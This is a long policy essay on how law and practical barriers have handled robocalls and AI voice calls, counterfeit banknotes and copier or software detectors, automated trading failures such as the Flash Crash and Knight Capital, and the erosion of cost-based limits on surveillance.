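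### What happened to the number of calls

No consistent count of robocalls goes back to 1991. The Congressional Research Service reports that Americans received 4.2 billion in April 2026, using figures from YouMail, a company that sells call blocking. That is almost 140 million a day, or about 13 for each person over the month. The 1991 figure of 18 million people a day isn't directly comparable, because it included calls from live salespeople, and the modern total includes welcome calls such as appointment reminders. Still, nobody could conclude from these numbers that the Act made automated calling rare. The monthly total often drops when regulators stop a major scam, then recovers as callers find a way round the obstacle. In December 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that robocalls were at a six-year high.

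Better definitions would not have prevented most of this. Internet calling let people call cheaply from anywhere in the world and "spoof" caller ID, so that the recipient sees a false number. A large share of illegal calls, perhaps most, come from abroad. The callers the FCC does identify rarely pay their fines. The FCC has to ask the Justice Department to collect fines in court, and the department pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. In 2023 the two agencies collected none of that year's penalties. When the Justice Department settled with a company over billions of illegal calls, it suspended the $10 million penalty because the company couldn't pay.

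In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which shifted attention from callers to the phone companies that carry their calls. Its best-known result is STIR/SHAKEN, a caller authentication system. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to each call to show how much the company can confirm. At the highest level, the company vouches for both the customer and the customer's right to use the number. At the middle level, it knows the customer but cannot confirm the number, and at the lowest it vouches for neither, as with many calls from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses it to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

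The FCC required large carriers to install the system by June 2021. Large carriers have finished over 95% of the work, but only about 45% of all call traffic carries the highest level of signature, partly because some small carriers still use old networks that cannot carry it. The signature is also only as reliable as the check behind it, and Lingo had given the fake Biden calls the highest rating. The system examines routing data, not sound, so it cannot detect an AI voice, and a liar who calls from a genuine number will pass.

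Other duties work by making carriers answer for their customers. Every voice provider has to file its plan against robocalls in a public database, and other companies must refuse calls from any provider that the FCC removes. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,300. When investigators trace an illegal campaign, each company must name the one that passed it the call, within 24 hours, until they reach the source. This is a chokepoint in the sense used earlier: a caller can change numbers in seconds but has to find some company willing to connect the calls. The FCC is still tightening it. On 19 November 2026 the agency voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*

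These duties apply whatever kind of dialler or voice the caller used. The evidence that they work is modest. The Congressional Research Service says STIR/SHAKEN is credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume calls between 2021 and 2022, but that its effect on the total is hard to isolate.

Some of the traffic may have moved to texts. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to Robokiller, another seller of blocking software. Texts were the most common way for impostors to contact victims in 2025. STIR/SHAKEN does not cover texts. The restriction on artificial voices does not cover them either, because a federal appeals court held in 2023 that a text has no voice. *Duguid* had also removed the autodialler restriction from texts sent to a list, just before the rise. The timing suggests that the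 ruling may have contributed, but texting was also cheap and convenient, and an impostor already committing fraud may not have cared about the Act.

### The rules on AI calls in late 2026

The 2024 ruling remains the FCC's main rule on AI voices. Later that year, the FCC proposed defining "AI-generated calls" and requiring callers to disclose them. The Congressional Research Service's survey of the agency's work up to May 2026 mentions no final rule of that kind. A House bill, the QUIET Act, would require similar disclosure. It would also double the maximum penalties for impersonating someone with intent to defraud if the fraudster used AI, but not if they hired a human mimic.

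Meanwhile the FCC has relaxed some of the conditions that apply to all robocalls, with or without AI. Since 25 November 2026, a caller has been able to require people to opt out by a single method it chooses, and to apply an opt-out from one category of informational message to that category alone. Both banks and consumer groups wanted opt-outs by category, because someone who stops payment reminders may still want fraud alerts. The law firm Wiley summarises the changes in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026).

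A more contentious request came from Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group. In August 2026 it asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI ones, without the recipient's consent. Under the proposal, they could call each number at most three times in 30 days and would have to offer an opt-out. The group said AI would help it reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

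Club for Growth's best argument is that the same calls are already lawful on home landlines. The FCC exempted non-commercial recorded calls to landlines in 1992, and the limits that Club for Growth proposes are the ones that apply to those calls today. In 1992 an artificial voice could only play a message. The exemption now also covers an AI system that can argue with a voter and adjust its pitch to the answers, though no regulator ever decided that such calls were harmless. Ohm's warning about neutral wording applies here, because the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" extended the exemption to this new danger as much as it extended the prohibition.

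### Why one phrase lasted

The same Congress wrote the restrictions on autodiallers and on artificial or prerecorded voices, and both describe technology, but they differ in what a caller has to give up to avoid them. Software isn't an autodialler if it works from a list, which costs little and probably brings in more sales than guessing numbers. To avoid using an artificial or prerecorded voice, the caller has to pay a person to talk, which restores the practical barrier that had limited unwanted calls. Anyone drafting a rule about AI could ask whether people can avoid each definition while keeping the low cost that caused the problem.

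The law's level of detail also mattered. Congress defined an autodialler by a technique, number generation, and the Supreme Court applied that definition as written. Congress left "artificial" undefined, which let the FCC apply the word to machines that nobody had built in 1991. Schuett would let lawmakers define techniques, among other things, instead of AI. This example suggests that such definitions become outdated quickly, though one statute is weak evidence. But leaving the word undefined also meant that businesses could not be sure until 2024 how the FCC would treat AI voices, and a judge may still disagree with the FCC.

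The phrase that lasted also has weak points. If a caller speaks live through software that makes him sound like the victim's grandson, the FCC's reasoning does not clearly apply, because a person is speaking. But the software saves him no labour, he can deceive only one family at a time, and fraud law already covers what he is doing.

The FCC already has a harder case before it. Joe Shields has asked the agency to rule on texting systems in which a worker only clicks "send", thousands of times an hour. In *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the FCC invited views on whether such a system is an autodialler. After *Duguid*, the answer should depend on whether the software generates phone numbers, not on what the worker does. Congress could instead require consent for any text that nobody wrote or chose to send to that particular person.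 It would then have to decide to what extent a worker who clicks several thousand times an hour is choosing who gets each text.

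## Counterfeit money: putting the safeguard in the copier and the software

American robocall law puts its duties on callers and phone companies, but central banks sought to deter counterfeiting through the companies that make colour copiers and image-editing software. Many of these products will not reproduce a banknote, regardless of who is using them or why.

For centuries counterfeiting took skill and money. Genuine dollars are printed from engraved metal plates, and a convincing imitation needed a craftsman, a press and suitable paper. Most serious counterfeiters were therefore organised criminals, whose large operations gave the police several chances to catch them, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study for the agency that prints American money.

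Colour copiers in the 1980s, and later scanners and desktop computers, let people imitate the look of a note without repeating the process that produced it. They could scan a note, tidy up the image and print it. According to the National Research Council, a leading image-processing system for graphic artists cost about $1 million in 1981, and by 2007 a far more capable one cost less than $2,000, including the computer. People could now print a few notes at home whenever they needed cash, which left the police with very little to track. The council had warned in 1985 that the new machines might create "an intractable enforcement problem" and seriously erode confidence in the currency.

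In 1995 digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes found in the United States. The share was nearly 40% by 2002, according to an official *Deterrence Fact Sheet*, and 54% by 2005. In the 2013 fiscal year it was nearly 60% by value, according to Secret Service figures in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). (The Secret Service investigates counterfeiting as well as guarding presidents.)

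Digital equipment took over the workshops even faster. In 1995, 29 of the printing operations that the Secret Service shut down were digital, or 18.9%. In 2005, 598 of 611 were digital, or 98%, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006). Yet only a little over half of the counterfeit notes found that year were digital. A small number of traditional printers, many of them abroad, still made most of the rest. Cheap equipment had greatly increased the number of counterfeiters, but most of them produced very little.

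### A longer statute and a harder note

Making false money was already a crime, whatever the method. The federal statute, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, forbids printing, photographing or "in any other manner" making a likeness of American currency without permission. But its provisions on equipment dealt with plates and stones. Congress amended them in the Counterfeit Deterrence Act of 1992, and until 2001 the statute covered computers by defining "plate", "stone" and "thing" to include any electronic method of copying a note. In 2001 Congress replaced that definition with a separate offence, which makes it a serious felony to make, scan, store or send an "analog, digital, or electronic image" of currency with intent to defraud.

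The new offence let prosecutors charge somebody who had scanned a note but not yet printed it. It names a technology, but "analog, digital, or electronic" covers almost every method, so counterfeiters can't escape it by changing equipment, as telemarketers did with the autodialler rule. The intent requirement protects people who scan notes innocently. The statute already required the Treasury to ensure that businesses, hobbyists and the press could use electronic copying legitimately without undue restriction, and Congress kept that provision.

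Better wording in the law could have only a limited effect, because prosecutors were not losing counterfeiting cases. The official fact sheet gives a conviction rate of about 99%. The police, however, had trouble finding the counterfeiters.

The government also redesigned the notes, which placed no new duty on anyone. The Treasury issued a new $100 note in 1996, the first significant redesign in almost seventy years, and began adding background colours in 2003, starting with the $20 note. The important changes were features that scanning and printing do not reproduce. A scanner records light reflected from the paper's surface, but a watermark shows up only when light passes through the paper, and colour-shifting ink changes as the note tilts.

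These features work only if somebody looks. Nearly 90% of counterfeit notes of $20 or less are poor copies that a person with minimal training could spot, according to *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025), a study by an economist at the U.S. Federal Reserve. Counterfeiters can also start with genuine paper. Nextgov describes a woman who removed the ink from $5 notes with degreaser and reprinted them as $50 and $100 notes on a Hewlett-Packard printer. She made up to $20,000 in two years. Notes like hers feel genuine and have a watermark, but it is the one for a $5 note.

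### How a machine recognizes a banknote

By 1993 one manufacturer was selling colour copiers that could detect certain banknotes. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) describes the method, drawing on a patent. The copier scans the page four times. The first scan finds roughly where a note might be, and the second finds its exact position and angle. The copier then calculates where the official seal should appear and checks for it. If the seal is there, the copier prints solid black over the image. The owner could also have the machine shut down after an attempt until a repairer reset it.

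This copier reportedly stored 32 images, four from each of eight currencies. A machine that works from stored pictures will miss any note not among them, and it may mistake a harmless voucher for money. The council's committee thought nobody would buy an expensive copier that kept rejecting lawful work. It suggested that countries agree on one distinctive feature for all their notes that a machine could easily find at any size or angle.

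Many countries later adopted something close to this. Their notes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles that colour copiers detect (Murdoch, 2006, *Software detection of banknote images*). A copier that finds the circles doesn't have to identify which country issued the note.

Home equipment was harder to safeguard, because the scanner, the editing program and the printer may all come from different companies. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a system for personal computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it. The core of this Counterfeit Deterrence System is a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, Currency News reports. This watermark is a signal in the printed artwork that software can detect, and is separate from the watermark in the paper. Adobe added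 the system to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003. *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), by the Cambridge computer scientist Murdoch, also lists Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software as containing detection code.

The central banks say that manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (Route Fifty, 2004) reports that the banks gave the code away. But there was some pressure on manufacturers, as a number of countries were considering legislation, import restrictions and preferences in government purchasing, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the central banks' group. The 1993 committee had recommended that the Treasury "strongly encourage" detectors. It wanted legislation to require a hidden code in every colour copy that would identify the machine and help the police trace it.

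### Whether counterfeiting rose

The amount of money people lost to counterfeits rose a great deal, but the amount of genuine money also rose. The table compares the two, using figures from the National Research Council, the Treasury and Judson. "Passed" means that somebody accepted the counterfeit as real.

| Year | Counterfeits passed in the US | US currency in circulation worldwide | Passed per $1 million in circulation |
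|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $17.1 million | $268 billion (end of 1990) | $64 |
| 1999 | $39.2 million | $601 billion | $65 |
| 2001 | $47.5 million | $612 billion | $78 |
| 2003 | $36.6 million | $690 billion | $53 |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | $759 billion | $74 |
| 2023 | $102 million | about $2,300 billion | $44 |

Between 1991 and 2005, the share of counterfeits made with digital equipment rose from almost zero to more than half, while the counterfeiting rate moved up and down without a clear trend. By 2023 the rate was well below its 1991 level. These rates understate counterfeiting among notes that change hands in American shops, because about half or more of the currency is abroad and people hoard some of the rest. If hoarding has grown, the rate has also fallen less than it appears to have.

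Another measure fell much more steeply, from 56.7 suspected counterfeits in every million $100 notes the Federal Reserve processed in 1996 to 7.6 in 2023. Some of that fall is probably due to shops and commercial banks stopping more counterfeits before they reach the Federal Reserve. In 2006 the Treasury reported that the Federal Reserve caught about one in five of the passed counterfeits that reached the Secret Service. By Judson's account, its share is now about one in thirty.

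The United States avoided the loss of confidence that the council feared in 1985, but Canada experienced some of it. When counterfeit Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11% of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes. McKenna and Hartzog would call this a case where scale is different. One fake costs the person left holding it $100, but when enough fakes circulate, people can't spend their genuine notes either.

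Judson credits the American decline partly to more secure notes and public education, and does not discuss detection in copiers or software. The timing supports that explanation. By the Treasury's figures, counterfeit $100 notes fell from 66.6 per million in 1997 to 20.6 in 2004, as the new design replaced the old one. A batch of high-quality fakes from Peru pushed the rate up again in 2005. Photoshop got its detector only towards the end of the 1997–2004 decline. The digital share of counterfeits also kept growing after the software arrived, which would be surprising if the software had stopped most people with a scanner and a printer.

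Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In about 2005, there were 1,000 counterfeits per million Canadian notes, 160 per million British notes, 65 per million euro notes and 5 per million American notes. The American figure is low partly because so many of the notes are $1 bills, which are hardly worth faking. Still, all four central banks belonged to the group that developed the detection system, so membership can't explain such large differences.

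Even so, the detectors probably put off some casual counterfeiters, but there is no good estimate of how many. An office worker who tries to copy a $20 note, gets a black page and gives up will never appear in the statistics. The 1993 committee recognised that nobody can count the counterfeits a safeguard has prevented. The redesigned notes, and the people and machines that check them, probably deserve most of the credit for limiting counterfeiting.

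### Why this safeguard was practical, and what it cost

Even a small benefit can justify a safeguard that costs very little. This one cost little partly because a few companies made most of the popular copiers, printers and editing programs, so the central banks could negotiate with them directly instead of having to reach millions of users.

The central banks also controlled the object they wanted machines to recognize. All notes of one design look the same, and the issuer can add a mark for machines to detect. Nobody can put such a mark on every fraudulent email, and an AI image generator can't determine from a woman's photograph whether she has agreed to a sexual picture based on it. Similarly, the developer of an AI model that can find software flaws can't always distinguish attackers from defenders by their requests, because both may ask for the same thing.

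The detectors didn't have to be very reliable either. The central banks' group calls its system "one of the layers of protection" in another version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A counterfeiter who gets round the software still has to hand the note to a cashier, who may check it. A safeguard inside a tool has to be much more reliable when nobody checks the tool's output before it does harm.

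The few people who needed a detailed scan of a banknote for a lawful purpose had a reasonable complaint. Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but Photoshop blocked him, according to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004). American law allowed one-sided colour copies that were clearly smaller or larger than a real note, but Network World's *Cisco next time?* pointed out that the Secret Service could not have used the new Photoshop to put a current $20 note on its own website. Adobe conceded to customers that the program would stop them scanning their own banknotes.

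The criminal statute dealt with this problem by requiring intent to defraud for the offence covering images and by directing the Treasury to protect legitimate uses. Photoshop could detect a banknote but couldn't determine whether the user intended fraud, and the voluntary arrangement gave Sheldon no exception.

Critics objected even more to the secrecy. According to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, the bankers asked Adobe not to announce the detector, and Adobe revealed it only after a customer asked on a support forum why Photoshop behaved oddly with a picture of a $20 note. Murdoch noted that even the programmers whose products contained the code did not know how it recognized a note. Network World's *No can scan* criticised Adobe for apparently shipping the code without inspecting it, and its sister article asked how Adobe could be sure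 the code did not spy on users.

The central banks had good reason to hide how the detector works, since counterfeiters could use the details to defeat it, but much less reason to hide that it exists, since counterfeiters discover that on their first attempt. Adobe now explains on its website, in *Photoshop and CDS*, that Photoshop blocks detailed images of banknotes, and names who asked for this. But users still have to trust that the code looks only for banknotes, and companies could extend the same arrangement to other kinds of image without any legislature voting.

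## Automated trading: rules for harm that happens too fast to stop

When a trading program sends a mistaken order to a stock exchange, another program may accept it within a thousandth of a second, before any person has looked at it the way a cashier looks at a banknote that might be forged.

An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and its computers match each new order with the best offer on the other side. Some trading algorithms carry out a decision that a person has made. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, the program divides the sale into small orders to avoid pushing the price down. Other algorithms choose the trades. A market-making program offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, earns the difference, and changes both prices when news arrives. The fastest firms, known as high-frequency traders,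 usually hold what they buy only briefly.

Traders used to shout and signal orders to each other on a trading floor. In *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal*, Massad (2016) said that a machine could generate between 1,600 and 2,000 orders in the time a floor trader took to hang up the phone and signal a bid. Massad was then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The floor's slowness was a practical barrier to harm, because a trader who misheard an instruction made one bad trade and somebody usually had time to stop the next.

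### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later described the afternoon's events in a joint report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier large sale, handled partly by hand, the fund took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

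High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then tried to sell them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose. The price had fallen about 3% in four minutes, and it fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

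Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many market-making firms had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved too far, and so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades were at least 60% above or below the prices of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

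*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on the Thursday of the crash as they had from Monday to Wednesday, and concluded that they did not cause it. If so, an inspector who examined any one of these firms on Wednesday might have found nothing wrong. The collapse came from how the programs interacted, so scale was different here in McKenna and Hartzog's sense.

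Knight Capital, by contrast, did enormous damage on its own. The firm handled about a tenth of American share trading. In July 2012 it set out to install new software on the eight servers of a system that sent orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated that function. The old function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains.

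When the market opened on 1 August, the function kept sending orders to fill 212 customer requests that it had already filled. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring system could not stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to send repeat orders too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages.

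### What punishment can reach

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A larger fine probably would not have prevented the accident, because nobody at Knight chose to make those trades and the firm already stood to lose far more than any likely penalty. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the threat of having to pay for harm is too weak when the harm may exceed what the responsible party owns, and that safety rules set in advance can then work better. Automation lets a firm cause that much harm in a morning, before a regulator can step in. Defenders of computer systems face a similar problem as they get less time to repair software flaws.

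Speed is therefore a good reason to require controls beforehand, but such controls need not single out machines. The five-second pause in 2010 applied to all orders, whether sent by a person or a program. Within weeks the SEC approved a similar technology-neutral rule for large companies' shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Pauses also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 American markets had almost 1,300 of them, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

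Punishment is more likely to work against people who intend the harm. *Spoofing* means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts them. A trader who wants to sell at a high price enters a small order to sell and several large ones to buy. Other traders take the large orders for real demand and raise their bids. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the large orders. Congress banned spoofing in American futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and defined it by the intent to cancel, without mentioning computers.

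Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, used a program that cancelled its large orders within fractions of a second. He received a three-year prison sentence in 2016. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing that included false orders its traders had entered by hand. A ban limited to spoofing by algorithm would not have covered those traders, so the case shows the equal-treatment principle working as its supporters hope.

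Intent is hard to prove because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. In Coscia's case, the programmer he had hired testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. If a program learns by trial and error to profit from placing and cancelling orders, prosecutors may have no such testimony to present to a jury. Prosecution is also slow. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, had used a spoofing program in the E-Mini market on the day of the Flash Crash. British police arrested him at the Americans' request almost five years later, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

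### Europe defines the machine

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 and names the technology. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders", such as the timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only chooses which exchange to send an order to.

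The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) details firms' duties. They must test algorithms away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must approve each one before use. Firms must also set limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem and include a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders.

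A kill switch would have only partly helped Knight, because it cannot undo completed trades. Another European requirement fits Knight's accident much better. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit works even if no one yet understands what has gone wrong.

But Knight was already subject to an American rule with a similar purpose. The SEC's market access rule of 2010 covers brokers with access to an exchange, whether or not they use algorithms. It requires them to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering whether the order system might malfunction. The SEC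 found that a written procedure requiring a second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight carried out its duty to install safeguards badly, and mentioning algorithms in the rule would not obviously have changed that.

A more detailed rule does make it harder for a compliance department to overlook something, and the European definition has held up well. A trader gives up much more by avoiding it than telemarketers did by avoiding the autodialler definition, because the trader has to set the price, timing and quantity by hand and so loses the speed. Some firms may argue that the definition doesn't cover them because an employee approves each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, rejects this argument in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), because a computer has still determined what the order contains.

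Few professional traders now fall outside the definition. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", and it expects even firms that trade without them to have controls against erroneous orders. In practice, the European regime has moved some way towards a general rule for everyone who trades.

MiFID II and its detailed rules do not specifically address AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk. ESMA applies the existing duties to AI, so a firm that retrains a machine-learning model should consider testing it again and should watch for small adjustments that add up to an untested change. The definition of algorithmic trading depends on what the software determines, not on the technique it uses, so lawmakers have not needed a new definition for AI.

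### The American rule that failed over source code

The CFTC proposed its own rule for automated traders, Regulation AT, in 2015 and revised it in 2016. It would have required certain trading firms to register, even if they held no customers' money, and to test and monitor their algorithms. Orders would have had to pass risk controls at the trading firm or its broker and again at the exchange. Firms would also have had to keep their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, and give it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena.

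Massad defended this last provision with a version of the equal-treatment principle. The CFTC had long inspected the records of people who traded "at human speed", including confidential records of their strategies, and he thought that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". On this view, the law sometimes has to name the technology to treat traders equally.

Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revised version. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, Giancarlo (2016) pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which lets the owner challenge the scope and timing of the demand. Both routes needed a vote of the commissioners, so the new one would be no faster. He doubted that the CFTC could keep valuable code safe from hackers and warned that foreign governments would copy the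 demand. FIA, the futures industry's association, quotes Richard Gorelick, a critic from the trading industry, who questioned whether the code would be useful at all and compared reading it to taking a car apart "to try to predict traffic patterns".

Gorelick's comparison suits the Flash Crash, which came from the interaction of many programs, but not Knight, where one firm's own software was at fault. Giancarlo's argument about subpoenas is harder to answer, because Massad never showed that access without a subpoena would let the CFTC learn anything more in time to prevent an accident. An opinion article in Markets Media proposed a compromise in which firms would preserve every version of their code and track important changes, but keep the code themselves. The European rules are similar in that firms must record who made each material change, who approved it and when.

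The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) that Regulation AT was based on the mistaken assumption that automated trading is riskier than other electronic trading. People also cause disruptions by mistyping orders. He added that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would become outdated, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did.

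In its place he proposed three principles, which the CFTC adopted that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must report significant disruptions. Because 96% of trading was already electronic, these principles are close to technology-neutral. They also place these duties on exchanges, so the CFTC does not have to register each trading firm.

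Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who opposed the withdrawal, complained that the principles were "all of three sentences long" and required nothing new of exchanges. The other, Dan Berkovitz, noted that the CFTC already had a general rule requiring exchanges to control such risks. He did not see why another general rule would be enough if that one was too vague. They had a strong case for keeping the parts of Regulation AT that did not concern source code, because the objections to seizing a firm's code had little to do with whether the firm should test its software or limit its orders.

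### Which approach has worked better

Europe's rules did not prevent a flash crash in the Nordic countries on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London, where the European rules still applied after Brexit, meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares from the rest before the trader cancelled the order. A warning had appeared on the screen, but the trader could dismiss it without reading all of it.

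As a result, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built them into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA now emphasises that firms must have blocks that traders cannot override. Tarbert could cite the incident as evidence that human error matters as much as automation. A supporter of the European approach could reply that the existing controls stopped most of a $444 billion mistake.

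The American approach failed in a comparable way. In the autumn of 2019, the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures (contracts on interest rates) reportedly rose tenfold as programs sent the exchange huge numbers of messages. The exchange raised its penalties and began disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought that limits like those in Regulation AT could have prevented the episode, while Tarbert's supporters could point out that the exchange fixed the problem without such limits.

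This does not show whether the European or American regime is better, because severe crashes are rare, many of the same firms trade on both continents, and American brokers and exchanges impose controls of their own. A useful comparison would count the erroneous orders that reached each market and measure how much they moved prices, before and after the European rules took effect. The available evidence mostly covers whether firms have controls, not how many accidents those controls prevent.

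### Changing the market so that speed matters less

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different solution in "The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" in 2015. They blamed exchanges for processing orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, while ten rivals send orders to buy at the old price. If all eleven are equally fast, a rival will get there first ten times out of eleven. Market makers recover these losses by charging all investors a little more to trade, and everyone has a reason to spend money on being slightly faster.

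Budish, Cramton and Shim measured one such race, to exploit price gaps between the E-Mini contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms needed faster equipment to win the race, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

They would replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the orders that arrive in that interval, finds the price at which supply meets demand, and carries out every trade at that price. In the example, the market maker's cancellation would usually arrive before the auction, even if it was slower than the rivals' orders. If it came too late, the ten rivals would bid against each other, which would push the price towards $10.05 and leave little profit from being first. The exchange would apply the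 same procedure to every order, so nobody would have to define what counts as an algorithm or inspect one.

A later study by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found that such races made up about a fifth of trading in the London shares they examined. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. That is a substantial benefit, but the auctions would mainly address the races. A tenth of a second between auctions would not have given Knight's staff time to find a faulty server, and the mutual fund's 20-minute sale in 2010 could have continued through 12,000 auctions. Exchanges would still need trading pauses, and firms would need limits on their own orders.

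Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, which would be worth less if speed mattered less. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used to match orders in batches every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that switched to batches alone would risk losing business to competitors that still traded continuously, so a regulator would probably have to require all exchanges to switch.

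## Tracking people: from police tails to AI analysis of purchased data

Cost has limited surveillance much as slowness limited the damage from mistakes on the old trading floors, though nobody designed either to be a safeguard. American police have never needed a judge's permission to follow someone through the streets. Few people minded, because following one suspect took several officers and no force could follow more than a handful of people at once.

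### A protection that nobody enacted

The law professor Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls a practical barrier of this kind a *latent structural constraint*. It is structural because it comes from the physical or technological state of the world, and latent because it is a side effect, unlike a fence, which people build to keep others out.

One of his examples is court records, which are open to the public and sometimes contain social security numbers and details of people's finances. When the records were on paper, a snooper had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone could do this for every case. That difficulty protected people's privacy until courts put searchable documents on the internet.

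Surden starts from a standard definition in legal theory, that a person has a right against some conduct when other people have a duty to refrain from it. If difficulty or expense reliably stops other people from doing something, it gives much the same protection as a duty. Until that changes, legislators have no reason to prohibit the conduct, so the absence of a law doesn't show that they approved of it. When a new technology removes the difficulty or expense, people are left as exposed as if the legislature had repealed a privacy statute, although a repeal would require a vote and people would notice it.

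These barriers also tend to fail suddenly. While a practical barrier works, it can protect people better than a law does, just as a speed limit built into a car's computer stops a driver who would break a legal limit and risk a fine. Once someone finds a cheap way round the barrier, there may be no protection left.

Surden wants policymakers to decide openly which of the lost protections were worth having, and to write laws narrower than the old barriers. He doesn't conclude that every lost barrier needs a law to replace it. The barriers were crude. The effort of searching court files must have stopped tenants from checking on their landlords as well as thieves from collecting Social Security numbers. Fugitives also lose a protection when tracking becomes easy, and few people would want to restore it. Surden's approach is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, choosing which protections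 to restore, to policymakers.

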